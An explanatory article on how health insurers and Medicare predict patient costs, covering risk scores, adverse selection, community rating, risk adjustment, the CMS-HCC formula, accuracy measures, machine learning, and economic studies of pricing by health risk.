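# Predicted Patient Costs in Health Insurance: Incentives, Selection and Discriminatory Pricing

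## What do health insurers predict, and what do they use it for?

Health insurers, and the public programmes that pay some of them, use models to predict what each person's medical care will cost over a set period, usually the next year. These predictions are based largely on age, sex and the illnesses in the person's records. Insurers use them to set premiums where the law allows. Governments use them to decide how much to pay private health plans. Plans and hospitals use them to choose patients for extra care or to decide how long to keep paying for treatment.

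The estimates matter because a small part of the population accounts for much of the spending. In 2023, the five percent of Americans with the highest costs accounted for nearly half of the country's health spending, averaging $72,918 each, according to *How Do Health Expenditures Vary Across the Population?* (2026) by the health policy research group KFF. The top one percent averaged $150,467. A model can identify only some of these high-cost patients beforehand, because many large bills come from unexpected accidents and illnesses.

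### A pool of ten people

Suppose ten people buy insurance together. Over the coming year, nine of them will each need $1,000 of care and the tenth will need $31,000, for a total of $40,000. An insurer that charges everyone the same price has to collect $4,000 from each to cover their care, leaving aside its running costs and profit.

If nobody knows who the expensive person will be, $4,000 suits all ten. Each of them faces a one-in-ten chance of a $31,000 bill, and most people will pay to be rid of a risk like that. But suppose the tenth person has a chronic illness that already shows in the medical records. Now the predicted costs are $1,000 for each of the nine and $31,000 for the tenth. Insurers and governments often turn such figures into risk scores, dividing a person's predicted cost by the average. The nine score 0.25 and the tenth scores 7.75. (A score of 1.0 marks an average patient,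 and this pool happens not to contain one.)

Once the nine can guess that they are healthy, they have a reason to leave, because each pays $3,000 more than their care is likely to cost. Some will stay anyway because they fear an accident that their medical records can't predict. If three leave, the remaining seven cost $37,000 in total and the break-even premium rises to about $5,300. If three more leave, it rises to $8,500. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that people who expect high costs buy more insurance than others at the same price. Van Kleef, Reuser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scope and Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets* that it can hurt the healthy as well as the sick. Healthy people go without insurance they would have bought at a price that matched their own risk, and the premium rises for those who remain each time another healthy person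 leaves.

An insurer can also use information about an applicant to decide whether to insure them and at what price, which is called underwriting. An underwriter could quote the nine $1,000 and the tenth $31,000, turn the tenth away, or insure the tenth for everything except the chronic illness. *Pre-existing Conditions and Medical Underwriting in the Individual Insurance Market* (Claxton, Cox and colleagues, 2016) describes how, until 2014, insurers in most US states underwrote people who bought their own policies. More than 50 million Americans have a condition, such as diabetes or a past heart attack, that would have made them uninsurable in that market, according to KFF's *How Health Insurers Responded to Applicants with Pre-existing Conditions*. Insurers refused far fewer people, because many had insurance through an employer or a public programme and never applied.

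Someone other than the patient can pay for coverage. Suppose a government takes responsibility for all ten people and pays a private plan $4,000 per person to cover them, regardless of how much care each one uses. This fixed payment is called capitation. The plan keeps what it does not spend, so it has a reason to prevent illness and cut useless treatment. It also makes $3,000 on each of the nine and loses $27,000 on the tenth.

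### Premiums, payments to plans, and care

The same predicted cost can serve three purposes, and the person who pays for a mistake differs from one to the next.

When an insurer sets a premium, its underwriters use the prediction to decide what to charge, so errors directly affect the applicant. If a model predicts $3,000 instead of $1,000 for one of the nine, that person pays $2,000 a year too much, unless a rival insurer with a better model offers a lower price. If it predicts $10,000 for the tenth person, the insurer loses $21,000. Taxpayers are little affected unless they subsidise premiums or pay for the care of people whom insurers turned away.

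When predicted costs are used to set payments to plans, a government agency or regulator uses the prediction, and the patient may never learn that it exists. If the prediction is too high, the plan keeps the surplus at the expense of taxpayers, or of other insurers in markets where insurers compensate one another. If it is too low, the plan loses money. It cannot bill the patient for the shortfall, but it has an incentive to encourage such patients to go elsewhere, and can do so by, for instance, excluding the specialists they rely on from its network.

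An error about one patient matters less when adjusting payments to risk than in the other uses, because a plan with thousands of members gains on some and loses on others. Risk adjustment aims to predict costs accurately on average for large groups, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises the US Congress. The harmful errors are those that are consistently too high or too low for a group of patients whom a plan can recognise.

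Plans, hospitals and clinics also use predictions to decide who gets care. A plan with one nurse to spare for the ten people might assign the nurse to whoever has the highest predicted cost, to try to keep that person out of hospital. If the model wrongly ranks one of the healthy nine highest, the nurse's time is largely wasted, and the tenth person goes without help and may get sicker. The plan or the taxpayer, depending on who covers the patient, then pays for the hospital stay the plan hoped to prevent. Even an accurate cost prediction can send the nurse to the wrong person, because someone who needs care but cannot get to a doctor costs little.

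When deciding whether to continue coverage, an insurer may predict how long a patient will need care instead of how much the care will cost. For example, a plan can estimate how many days of nursing care a patient will need after an operation and use that to decide when to stop paying. If the estimate is too low, the patient has to pay for the remaining days or go home early.

### Community rating and risk adjustment

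Many countries have community rating, a rule that insurers may not vary premiums with a person's health. Under this rule, all ten people in the pool pay $4,000. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act (ACA) has applied such a rule since January 2014 to the insurance that individuals and small employers buy. Insurers in those markets may vary a plan's premium only by age, tobacco use, family size and area.

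The limits appear in *Market Rating Reforms*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees these markets. Insurers may charge the oldest adults at most three times what they charge the youngest, and tobacco users at most one and a half times what they charge everyone else. An insurer that charges its youngest adults $300 a month can therefore charge its oldest up to $900, or up to $1,350 if they use tobacco. For a family, insurers normally add up a rate for each member. All insurers in a state must use the same rating areas. Some states impose tighter rules.

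Community rating keeps the tenth person from being charged a $31,000 premium, but it also means the insurer expects to lose $27,000 on that person and gain $3,000 on each of the others. In these markets the insurer generally has to accept everyone who applies, but it can still design its plans and advertising to attract healthy people, which economists call risk selection.

Competition between insurers makes the problem worse, even if none of them tries to avoid anyone. Suppose the ten people are split between two plans, so that plan A has five healthy members and plan B has four healthy members and the tenth person. At a premium of $4,000 per person, each plan collects $20,000. Plan A spends $5,000 and makes a profit of $15,000, while plan B spends $35,000 and loses $15,000. Plan B would have to charge $7,000 per person to break even, but plan A could cut its premium to $1,000, and plan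 B's healthy members would soon switch to plan A. The tenth person would be left alone in plan B with a premium close to $31,000, although neither insurer had charged anyone according to their health.

To prevent this, regulators use risk adjustment, which European writers usually call risk equalisation. They raise or lower the payments to each plan according to its members' risk scores. In the example, the regulator would take $15,000 from plan A and give it to plan B. Both plans would then break even at $4,000. Neither would gain from having healthier members, so a plan would have to provide care more cheaply or more attractively to do better.

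That result depends on accurate predictions. Suppose the formula predicts costs of $2,000 for each healthy person and $22,000 for the tenth. The total is still $40,000, so the formula is correct on average. But the regulator now moves only $10,000 from plan A to plan B, so each healthy member still brings a profit of $1,000 and the tenth person a loss of $9,000. Gaps like this persist in practice, even under the Dutch formula, which is among the most sophisticated in the world. *High-risk pooling for mitigating risk selection incentives in health insurance markets* (Withagen-Koster, van Kleef and Eijkenaar, 2024) cites survey evidence that the Dutch formula left insurers a predictable profit of around 180 euros a year on each person in good health and a loss of around 500 euros on each person in fair or poor health.

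Much as in the example, the ACA pairs community rating with risk adjustment, which moves money between the insurers in a state. According to CMS's *Interim Summary Report on Individual and Small Group Market Risk Adjustment* (2026), the purpose is to weaken insurers' incentive to design or market their plans to avoid higher-risk people, such as those with chronic conditions. CMS's *Summary Report on Individual and Small Group Market Risk Adjustment Transfers* (2026) puts the 2025 transfers, in absolute value, at about 11 percent of premiums in the main market for individuals and 3.9 percent in the market for small employers. In the individual market, the quarter of insurers with the lowest claims contributed 13.2 percent of their premiums on average, and the quarter with the highest claims received 15.5 percent. The money therefore moves in the intended direction, but it is harder to tell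 from these figures whether the amounts are right, because an insurer whose members cost far more than their risk scores predict would also receive a payment, though one that was too small.

Risk adjustment compensates insurers for their sicker members, as van Kleef and colleagues point out, but a healthy customer is still charged $4,000 for $1,000 of expected care and may prefer to go uninsured. Keeping that customer in the pool requires another measure, such as a subsidy or a legal requirement to have insurance. The ACA's Marketplaces, where people without employer or public coverage buy insurance, now rely mainly on subsidies for people on low incomes. The federal government no longer penalises people who go uninsured, though some states do.

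Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland also combine community rating with risk adjustment. *Regulated Competition in Health Insurance Markets on Two Sides of the Atlantic* (Kauer, McGuire and colleagues, 2026) compares all three with the Marketplaces. The largest difference for the pool of ten is that these countries make insurance compulsory, so the healthy nine cannot drop out. Swiss insurers may vary premiums by region and age group, while most Germans pay a contribution that depends on their income.

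### Medicare Advantage

Much of the evidence on risk-adjusted payment comes from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities or serious illness. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals directly for each service. In Medicare Advantage, a private plan provides the coverage instead, and Medicare pays the plan by capitation. Members usually accept a limited network of doctors and need the plan's approval before some treatments. In return, they get a cap on out-of-pocket costs and often extras such as dental care. *Medicare Advantage in 2026* (Freed, Biniek and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 35 million people have chosen a private plan, 55 percent of the roughly 64 million who could. UnitedHealth Group and Humana cover 46 percent of Medicare Advantage members.

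Medicare pays a plan a base rate multiplied by the member's risk score. The base rate depends on the plan's bid, which is its estimate of what it will spend to cover a person of average cost, and on a legal ceiling for each county. If the base rate were $12,000, a plan would receive $6,000 for a member with a score of 0.5 and $24,000 for one with a score of 2.0. MedPAC projects that Medicare will pay plans $615 billion in 2026, an average of $16,242 per member.

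MedPAC also estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion, or 14 percent, more on private plan members than it would have spent on them in traditional Medicare, mainly because the payment system overpredicts what they will cost. Plans return part of the extra money to members as added benefits. Taxpayers supply most of the extra money. Medicare beneficiaries supply the rest through their premiums for doctors' services, which are about $175 a year higher as a result, even for people who never joined a private plan. Congress had hoped that private plans would save Medicare money. When Medicare first made risk-based payments to them in 1985, it set the payments at 95 percent of what traditional Medicare spent, on the expectation that efficient plans would share their savings with the public. MedPAC estimates that private plans as a whole have never cost Medicare less than the traditional programme.

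## How is a patient's cost predicted, and how accurately?

Medicare uses a formula called the CMS-HCC model to predict what each Medicare Advantage member will cost. HCC stands for hierarchical condition category, a group of related illnesses that the formula treats alike. CMS publishes the weight of every category that affects payment, so anyone can work out a patient's score by hand.

The current edition, version 28, became the only basis for scores in ordinary Medicare Advantage plans in 2026, according to Shapiro's *Calendar Year (CY) 2026 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information*, a memo from CMS to the plans. CMS had proposed re-estimating the weights on newer data, but its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) keeps them the same for 2027.

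### From diagnoses to a payment

CMS's *Report to Congress* (2024) illustrates the formula with an imaginary 74-year-old man. He lives at home and has Medicare as well as full benefits from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Over one year, doctors and hospitals give him eight diagnosis codes: one for diabetes with complications, two for heart failure, one for a heart attack, one for unstable angina (a dangerous kind of chest pain), and one each for a cough, a bruised hand and a sprained wrist.

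First, CMS sorts the more than 74,000 diagnosis codes available to American doctors into 266 categories. Only 115 of these categories affect payment, and about nine in ten codes have no effect on the score. Both heart failure codes fall into the same category, so they count once. The cough, the bruise and the sprain don't affect the score. CMS leaves out vague or minor conditions, conditions that doctors can cure permanently, such as appendicitis, and conditions that leave a lot to the doctor's discretion, such as osteoarthritis.

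The formula then applies a hierarchy, counting only the most severe category when several describe the same disease. Coronary artery disease has four levels, with a heart attack at the top and unstable angina just below. The man has had both, so only the heart attack counts. Unrelated diseases add up, so his diabetes and heart failure count too.

To find out what each category is worth, CMS runs a regression on people in traditional Medicare, where it can see both the diagnoses and the bills. For version 28 it used the 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending of about 29 million people. The regression treats a person's predicted cost as a sum:

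*predicted cost = amount for age and sex + amount for each condition + amounts for certain combinations*

It picks the amounts that give the smallest total when the errors, meaning the gaps between predicted and actual spending, are squared and added up over everyone. CMS then divides each amount by the average predicted cost, $10,402.85, to turn dollars into weights. For the man of 74, the result looks like this:

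| Item | Weight | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70 to 74 | 0.626 | $6,512 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.186 | $1,938 |
| Heart failure | 0.406 | $4,220 |
| Heart attack | 0.493 | $5,128 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.183 | $1,905 |
| Total | 1.894 | $19,703 |

The fifth row is there because diabetes and heart failure together cost more than the sum of their separate amounts. People with five or more of the conditions that affect payment also get an extra amount for the number of conditions. This man has three, so he gets none.

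His risk score of 1.894 means that CMS expects him to cost almost twice the average. CMS adjusts the score before calculating the payment. Average scores in traditional Medicare have risen since the weights were set, so for 2027 CMS divides every score by 1.079 to bring the average back to about 1.0. It then takes off 5.9 percent, because private plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would for the same patients. This lowers the man's score to about 1.65, so with a base rate of $12,000, his plan would receive about $19,800 for the year. If nobody had recorded his diabetes, his score would have left out both the diabetes weight and the weight for the combination, and the plan would have received about $3,900 less.

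The same disease can carry different weights for different people, because CMS estimates separate sets of weights for people over and under 65, for those with full, partial or no Medicaid benefits, and for long-term nursing home residents. *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level* (Johnson, 2026), a presentation to MedPAC, gives the example of a 74-year-old woman without Medicaid. Her age and sex contribute 0.395, diabetes with chronic complications adds 0.166 (against 0.186 for the man), and vascular disease with complications adds 0.455. Her total of 1.016 is almost exactly the Medicare average, despite her two serious conditions, because a minority of very expensive patients raises that average.

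### Last year's diagnoses or this year's

The man's heart attack raises his score only in the year after it happens, because the CMS-HCC model is prospective, which means it uses one year's diagnoses to predict the next year's spending. In the year of the heart attack, his plan has to cover the hospital stay out of a payment based on his health the year before. People who have just joined Medicare don't have a full year of diagnoses, so CMS scores them only on personal characteristics such as age and sex.

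A concurrent model uses diagnoses from the same year as the spending. It can explain more of the differences in spending between people, since a heart attack and its hospital bill fall in the same year, but it explains costs only after the fact, so a plan cannot use it in January to decide whom to help. It also shifts part of the cost of unexpected illness to the payer or the other insurers, whereas a prospective model leaves that cost with the plan. The ACA's formula is concurrent.

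Prospective models give more weight to chronic diseases, which continue to cost money, and concurrent models give more weight to sudden events. CMS uses this difference as one of its tests of whether a condition is chronic. A condition passes if its prospective weight is more than 0.8 times its concurrent weight.

A new Medicare programme combines both approaches. It pays accountable care organisations, groups of doctors and hospitals that take responsibility for the cost of their patients in traditional Medicare. CMS's *Long-term Enhanced Accountable Care Organization Design (LEAD) Model Risk Adjustment Overview* (2026) assigns most patients to a prospective model and those with high needs to a concurrent one, because the health of high-needs patients can change quickly. CMS found that many of these patients had high costs in the months before they met the definition of high needs. The concurrent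 model therefore covers that earlier spending too, such as the March spending of a patient who has a crisis that month and meets the definition in July. It adds an amount that depends on the quarter in which the patient first qualified.

### Why one person's costs are hard to predict

Spending is very uneven within Medicare too. In the data that CMS used for version 28, a tenth of the people accounted for around 60 percent of the spending. Among people over 65 without Medicaid, average spending for the year ranged from $43 in the lowest-spending tenth to $67,768 in the highest.

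Some of that gap is foreseeable. Diabetes and heart failure last for years, and people who have them tend to have higher than average costs each year. But the previous year's codes may contain no sign of a coming broken hip or first heart attack. Severity also varies within a category, so two people with identical scores can need very different amounts of care. Park (2018), in *Understanding Unintended Consequences of Risk Adjustment and Proposing Alternative Risk Adjustment*, points out that actual costs vary most around the prediction among people with the highest scores, where the most money is at stake.

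Any formula of this kind will therefore predict too much for people whose costs turn out to be low and too little for those whose costs turn out to be high. When CMS sorted people by actual spending, it found that the previous version of the model had overpredicted costs for the lowest-spending 80% and underpredicted them for the other 20%.

CMS does not regard this as a failure. It quotes the American Academy of Actuaries, which calls predicting individual spending "both impossible and unnecessary". If an insurer knew in advance who would fall ill, when and how badly, there would be no uncertainty left to insure. This argument is good when the predictions are used to set payments to large plans, but weaker when a clinic uses them to choose which patient gets a nurse.

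### R-squared and the predictive ratio

Two statistics describe how accurate a formula is. R-squared measures how well it tells individuals apart:

*R-squared = 1 − (sum of the formula's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)*

A formula's R-squared is 0 if it does no better than predicting the average cost for everyone, and 1 if its predictions are perfect. From 1985 to 1999, Medicare adjusted payments only for characteristics such as age and sex, and its formula had an R-squared of 0.0077. In 2000, Medicare added the most serious reason for a hospital stay, which raised the R-squared to 0.055. In 2004, it added diagnoses from outpatient care and doctors' visits, which raised it to about 0.10.

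Version 28 has a separate R-squared for each set of weights. Among people living at home, it ranges from 0.1159 for those over 65 with partial Medicaid benefits to 0.1889 for disabled people under 65 with full benefits. It is 0.1355 for the largest group, people over 65 without Medicaid. CMS calculated the older figures on different samples, so small differences between versions mean little, but the long-term rise in R-squared is real.

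An R-squared of 0.1355 means that the formula's squared error is 13.55 percent lower than it would be if the formula predicted the average cost for everyone. The square root of the average squared error, which is easier to interpret because it is in dollars, is only about 7 percent lower, so the formula improves predictions for individuals modestly.

R-squared is also a harsh measure because it squares errors, which gives a few huge bills a lot of influence. One error of $100,000 counts as much as ten thousand errors of $1,000. A formula can usefully separate people with chronic illnesses from healthy people and still score poorly because it didn't predict some catastrophic accidents.

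The predictive ratio is a group's predicted spending divided by its actual spending, so a ratio of 1.1 means the prediction was 10 percent too high. Because CMS pays for groups, it prefers this measure. It regards any ratio between 0.90 and 1.10 as reasonable.

Suppose ten patients have the same diagnoses and a predicted cost of $10,000 each. Nine of them cost $2,000 each and the tenth costs $82,000. The total is $100,000, as predicted, so the predictive ratio is a perfect 1.0, even though the prediction was $8,000 too high for each of the nine and $72,000 too low for the tenth. A plan paid the predicted cost for each patient would break even if it enrolled all ten, but would make $72,000 if it enrolled only the nine low-cost patients.

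Version 28 looks excellent by this measure. When CMS sorted everyone in its sample into ten equal groups by predicted cost, the average prediction was within 1.4 percent of actual spending in every group. In the most expensive group, the formula predicted $35,575 per person, and actual spending was $35,429. Even for the top thousandth, whose actual costs averaged $120,949, the prediction was less than 3 percent too low.

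Part of this success is built into the method, because a regression of this kind gets the average right for any group that has its own weight, at least in the data used to estimate the weights and unless someone overrides that weight. CMS points out that Medicare's old formula could have predictive ratios close to 1.0 for every age and sex group while hardly distinguishing sick people from healthy ones. CMS also calculated the ratios for version 28 on the same people whose spending had determined the weights.

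Grouping people by something the formula leaves out is a harder test. CMS did this by counting each person's chronic conditions, including those that do not affect payment. Predicted costs were 60 percent too high for people without Medicaid who had no chronic conditions, and 11 percent too low for people with HIV who had ten or more. Errors like these give a plan a reason to prefer some patients to others.

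Predictions also become less accurate as prices, treatments and the population change, so CMS re-estimates the weights from time to time. New data can also cause problems, because the weights reflect whatever traditional Medicare paid for. When CMS prepared the models for its accountable care programme, it removed spending on skin substitutes, which are expensive wound coverings, and on two items with highly suspicious billing. Leaving this spending in would have raised the weights of the conditions linked to it and lowered all the others.

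Johnson tested the formula on whole plans, using their bids, which are forecasts of their costs before any correction for members' health. Plans with sicker members should bid more and have higher average risk scores. If the scores captured all the differences in members' health, dividing each bid by the plan's average score would leave only differences in efficiency, overheads, profit and the plans' own forecasts. Dividing by the score narrowed the range considerably. But in 2024, after a further correction for local costs, the adjusted bid at the 90th percentile was still about 40 percent higher than the one at the 10th. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from errors in the formula, and Johnson calls the analysis preliminary.

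### What machine learning adds

In a linear formula, someone has to choose in advance which combinations of illnesses add their own amount to the predicted cost. Machine-learning methods search for such combinations in the data. A decision tree, for example, might split people by age, then by whether they have kidney disease, and so on. It then predicts that each person will cost the average for their final group. Boosted trees are a long series of small trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. An ensemble combines the predictions of several different methods.

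*A Machine Learning Framework for Plan Payment Risk Adjustment* (Rose, 2016) was an early test of ensembles. Rose used 2011 and 2012 records of privately insured Americans to compare ordinary regression, decision trees, neural networks and other methods with an ensemble of them all. The ensemble had the highest R-squared when each method was judged on people whose data it had not been fitted to. A formula with far fewer variables kept much of the accuracy of the full one, which suggests that many variables in a traditional formula add little.

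Irvin, Kondrich and colleagues (2020) compared boosted trees with linear regression in *Incorporating Machine Learning and Social Determinants of Health Indicators*. They fitted their models to data on about a million privately insured adults and tested them on another 260,000. With the same diagnoses and personal details, R-squared rose from 0.327 for linear regression to 0.388 for boosted trees. The average error fell from $6,992 to $6,637 per person, or about 5 percent. That improvement is useful for dividing billions of dollars among insurers, but predictions were still off by thousands of dollars per person on average.

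Irvin and colleagues also added facts about people's neighbourhoods, such as the poverty rate. For people in areas with high poverty, high inequality or many uninsured residents, this reduced the underprediction by roughly $200 per person a year.

The regression in that study had more than twice the R-squared of Medicare's formula, but the two were tested on different populations. R-squared is useful for comparing methods only when they are tested on the same people.

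Better data can help as much as a better method, but more data does not always help. When CMS tried using two years of diagnoses instead of one, predictions did not improve meaningfully overall, and they got worse for people with between one and two years of records. Surveys about daily life have been more useful, because people who have trouble with activities such as bathing, dressing or walking cost more than their diagnoses predict. CMS makes an extra payment to certain plans that serve very frail people.

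More recent models are trained much as language models are, but on medical histories instead of text. They learn to predict the next diagnosis, procedure or prescription in a patient's record. *Introducing the Large Medical Model* (Sahu, Marriott and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained on the insurance claims of more than 140 million patients, and reports that it predicted costs 14.1 percent better than the best commercial models. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler and colleagues, 2025) describes another, trained on the health records of 118 million patients. Without further training, it generally matched or beat models built specifically for each of 78 tasks. These included predicting diagnoses, which is a large part of predicting costs.

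These studies used other populations and points of comparison, so it is uncertain how much of this progress would carry over to Medicare payments. Johnson lists machine learning among the options that could make the payment formula more accurate, but notes that more complex models may be harder to interpret.

### Why Medicare still uses a linear formula

Transparency also matters in Medicare's payment formula. CMS chose this family of models for use from 2004 partly because analysts and doctors would find changes to it easy to follow. A plan that disputes a payment can check the calculation line by line. If the formula were an ensemble of hundreds of trees, the plan could reproduce the number but would struggle to explain why one patient scored higher than another.

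CMS also requires that no condition have a negative weight and that a more severe form of a disease never have a lower weight than a milder one. Otherwise a doctor could lower a plan's payment by recording an additional, accurate diagnosis. A regression fitted purely for accuracy could break these rules, so CMS overrides any result that does.

Payments also need to be fairly stable, because plans set their bids and benefits before the year begins. CMS phased in version 28 over three years. When it proposed new weights for 2027, many commenters objected that they would underpredict costs for people with several chronic conditions, and some warned that the change could destabilise smaller and specialised plans. CMS replied that updating the data always raises some weights and lowers others, and that this does not make the new model inaccurate, but it kept the old weights.

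The most important reason is probably gaming. A variable that predicts costs very well can stop doing so once payment depends on it. The number of times someone saw a doctor last year is a good predictor of next year's spending, but a formula that paid for visits would encourage plans to arrange more of them. CMS therefore excludes categories that depend entirely on a procedure or a piece of equipment, so that it pays for illnesses rather than services. CMS has also asked for comments on the idea of inferring members' health solely from the care they use. Brookings (2026) raises a similar objection to this idea, warning that it could seriously distort how care is delivered.

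CMS accepts some loss of accuracy to limit gaming. Version 28 of its formula gives diabetes the same weight whether the patient has severe acute complications, chronic complications or none. A plan therefore gains nothing by recording a more serious form of the disease, but the formula underpredicts the costs of people with severe acute complications by 15 percent.

Machine learning could still be used despite these concerns. Programmers can constrain boosted trees so that an extra diagnosis never lowers the prediction, and CMS could use machine learning to find useful categories while keeping a linear formula for payments. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *A Vision for Modernizing Medicare Risk Adjustment*, published in September 2026, argues that Medicare should modernise the present system because it was built around the data and technology of two decades ago. It adds that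 Medicare should first decide what it wants risk adjustment to accomplish, and that better prediction should not be the only guide.

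## What happens when each person is charged their predicted cost?

When all ten people in the pool pay the same price, the premium rises each time a healthy person leaves, reaching $31,000 once all nine healthy people have gone. If the insurer instead charges each person their predicted cost, the nine pay $1,000 each and can stay, but their premiums will jump if they develop a chronic illness. Economists have tried to work out which problem is worse.

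### A death spiral at Harvard

In 1994, Harvard University offered its employees one generous health plan with a wide choice of doctors and five cheaper plans with tighter networks. The generous plan's premium for a single person was about $800 a year higher than the average of the others, but Harvard paid most of the difference, so an employee paid only about $280 extra for it. Roughly a fifth of employees chose it.

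*Paying for Health Insurance* (Cutler and Reber, 1998) studies what happened when Harvard began, in 1995, to contribute the same amount whichever plan an employee picked. For a family, the extra cost of the generous plan rose from about $500 a year to $1,000. Two unions, with about 3,000 of the 10,000 full-time employees, did not accept the change until 1996, so their members served as a comparison group. The generous plan's share fell by four percentage points among employees under the new rule and barely changed among the others.

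The employees who left the generous plan were 46 years old on average, and those who stayed were 50. The plan lost money, so its insurer raised the premium by 16 percent after inflation, and the extra cost for a family reached $2,000 in 1996. More people left, and the insurer found from their bills that they had spent $1,893 each in the previous year, against $2,648 for those who stayed. Harvard and the insurer closed the plan after a second year of losses, completing what economists call a death spiral.

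Cutler and Reber estimate that the change harmed employees by an amount equal to 2 to 4 percent of Harvard's previous insurance costs, because some people valued the generous plan at more than it actually cost to provide. Harvard's premiums also fell by 5 to 8 percent as the plans competed harder. These savings came mostly out of insurers' profits, so they benefited Harvard without benefiting society as a whole.

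One of the cheaper plans, run by the same insurer, closed too. It had cut its premium in 1995 to compete, lost money, and then raised the premium sharply, after which two-thirds of its members left. Those who left had used 23 percent fewer services than the plan's average member. Harvard's insurance as a whole survived. Only 1 or 2 percent of employees gave it up altogether in any one year, and three of the surviving plans began to offer some cover outside their networks. Harvard was still paying most of the premium, which gave healthy employees a good reason to stay insured that people who buy their own insurance without a subsidy don't have.

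### Using thin cover to find the healthy

Insurers that cannot tell who is healthy can design policies that only healthy people will want. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models the consequences, assuming that customers know their own risk, insurers do not, and each customer buys one policy.

Suppose 100 customers each have an income of $60,000 and might face a medical bill of $30,000. The chance is 10 percent for 95 of them and 50 percent for the other five. An insurer that covers everyone in full breaks even by charging $3,600 per person. A rival then offers a policy that pays 80 percent of the bill for $2,700. A healthy customer who switches saves $900 for certain and takes on a one-in-ten chance of having to pay $6,000, which most people would accept. A high-risk customer who switched would have a one-in-two chance of paying the $6,000, and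 so stays with the first insurer. The rival earns about $300 on each healthy customer, while the first insurer is left with the five high-risk customers, who each pay $3,600 and cost an average of $15,000.

Rothschild and Stiglitz show that any single policy for everyone is open to this kind of attack. If the market settles at all, high-risk customers buy full cover for $15,000. Healthy customers pay a rate that matches their low risk, but they can buy only a little cover, because a larger policy at that rate would attract the high-risk customers too. The amount they can buy depends on how much people dislike risk. If people's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their income, a common assumption in economics, healthy customers can insure only about 15 percent of the bill, paying $445 for a policy that pays out roughly $4,450. They would pay $3,000 for full cover, but insurers would lose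 money selling it at that price because high-risk customers would buy it too.

High-risk customers gain nothing from this arrangement, since they pay the same as they would if there were no healthy customers. If they admitted to being high-risk, healthy customers could have full cover and nobody would be worse off.

The market may also never settle. If only five in 100 customers were high-risk, an insurer could offer everyone full cover for $3,650. Both groups would prefer this to the two separate policies, and the insurer would make a small profit until a rival drew the healthy customers away again. If 20 in 100 were high-risk, full cover for everyone would cost $5,400. The healthy customers would refuse to pay that much, so the separate policies would last.

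Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko revisited the model about forty years later and let insurers and customers choose what to disclose. They found that the market then always reaches an equilibrium. Everyone buys the same basic policy, and high-risk customers top it up to full cover at their own higher rate, without disclosing it. The partial cover in the original model therefore depends on insurers being able to stop their customers from buying a second policy elsewhere.

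### Reclassification risk

Insurers don't need this screening if they can see each customer's risk. Rothschild and Stiglitz note that the market then splits by level of risk, and everyone buys full cover at a price that matches their own risk. In the example, healthy customers pay $3,000 and high-risk customers pay $15,000.

That solves the problem for a single year, but people's health changes. Suppose everyone in the pool of ten starts the year without a chronic illness, and one of them develops one in June. A one-year policy pays for that person's care only until December, though the illness may last for decades. In January the insurer's model takes the diagnosis into account, and the premium rises to $31,000. Economists call the danger of such a jump reclassification risk.

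The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued more generally in 1971 that information can leave everyone worse off if it arrives before they can insure. If the ten people sign up on Monday for $4,000 each and a test on Tuesday shows which of them will need $31,000 of care, the contract still protects that person. If the test comes first, nine of them will refuse to pay $4,000, and no insurer will cover the tenth for less than $31,000. The group's care costs $40,000 either way, but testing first removes the chance to share that cost.

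This argument applies most clearly to information that nobody can use to improve anyone's health. A test that helps a doctor prevent the illness may be worth having even if it ruins the insurance. The argument also depends on what insurers are allowed to do with the result. Under community rating, learning who is ill does not change what anyone pays, though healthy people may still leave.

### Which loss is larger?

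Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015), in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, compared the damage from adverse selection and from reclassification risk. They used insurance choices and medical claims from 2004 to 2009 at a large American employer, which replaced its health plans during that time and made everyone choose again. Three of the new plans covered the same doctors and treatments and differed only in what patients had to pay, so people's choices among them revealed how much they would pay to avoid risk. A person with the average dislike of risk would just about accept a coin toss between winning $1,000 and losing $693.

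Next, they predicted each person's costs from past diagnoses, using standard software. The predictions accounted for about 24 percent of the variation in yearly spending, so most of the risk remained to be insured. They then simulated a market for 10,372 people aged 25 to 65, who spent $6,099 a year on average. Everyone had to buy either a generous plan that covered about 90 percent of costs or a basic plan that covered about 60 percent.

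Under community rating, the generous plan disappeared, much as one had at Harvard, and everyone bought the basic plan for $4,051. The loss from adverse selection was $619 a year, which is what people would have paid to have the generous plan instead, at a premium equal to its average cost for the whole population.

Handel and colleagues then let insurers divide people into four equal groups by predicted cost. About a third of the healthiest group now bought the generous plan. But the premium for the basic plan ranged from $289 in the healthiest group to $9,802 in the sickest, and people move between groups over their lifetimes. To value that risk, they calculated the yearly payment up to age 65 that would compensate a 25-year-old, who does not yet know how their health will turn out, for the change in pricing. For someone with a steady income it was $3,082, about half of average medical spending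 and five times the loss from adverse selection. This figure already allows for the better cover that some people get.

As insurers used finer predictions, more people bought the generous plan, but the loss grew:

| How insurers set prices | Share of people in the generous plan | Yearly loss compared with community rating |
|---|---|---|
| Four health groups | 10% | $3,082 |
| Ten health groups | 17% | $5,357 |
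| Fifty health groups | 37% | $11,578 |
| Each person's own predicted cost | 73% | $14,733 |

The figures in the lower rows are hard to take literally, though the direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. A loss of $14,733 is more than twice what the average person spent on care. Handel and colleagues warn that losses under very fine pricing can become implausibly large, because their method assumes people are as cautious about much bigger sums as they are in ordinary insurance choices.

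The main finding holds up fairly well under other assumptions. When people could save and borrow freely in a simplified version of the model, the loss from pricing by four groups fell from $3,352 to $1,540 a year, and the loss from adverse selection fell from $765 to $269. Managers were an exception because their pay rose steeply with age, so they gained from low premiums in youth. If they could not borrow, they were $886 a year better off with health-based prices than with community rating. But even they preferred community rating once premiums could also vary with age, as the ACA allows.

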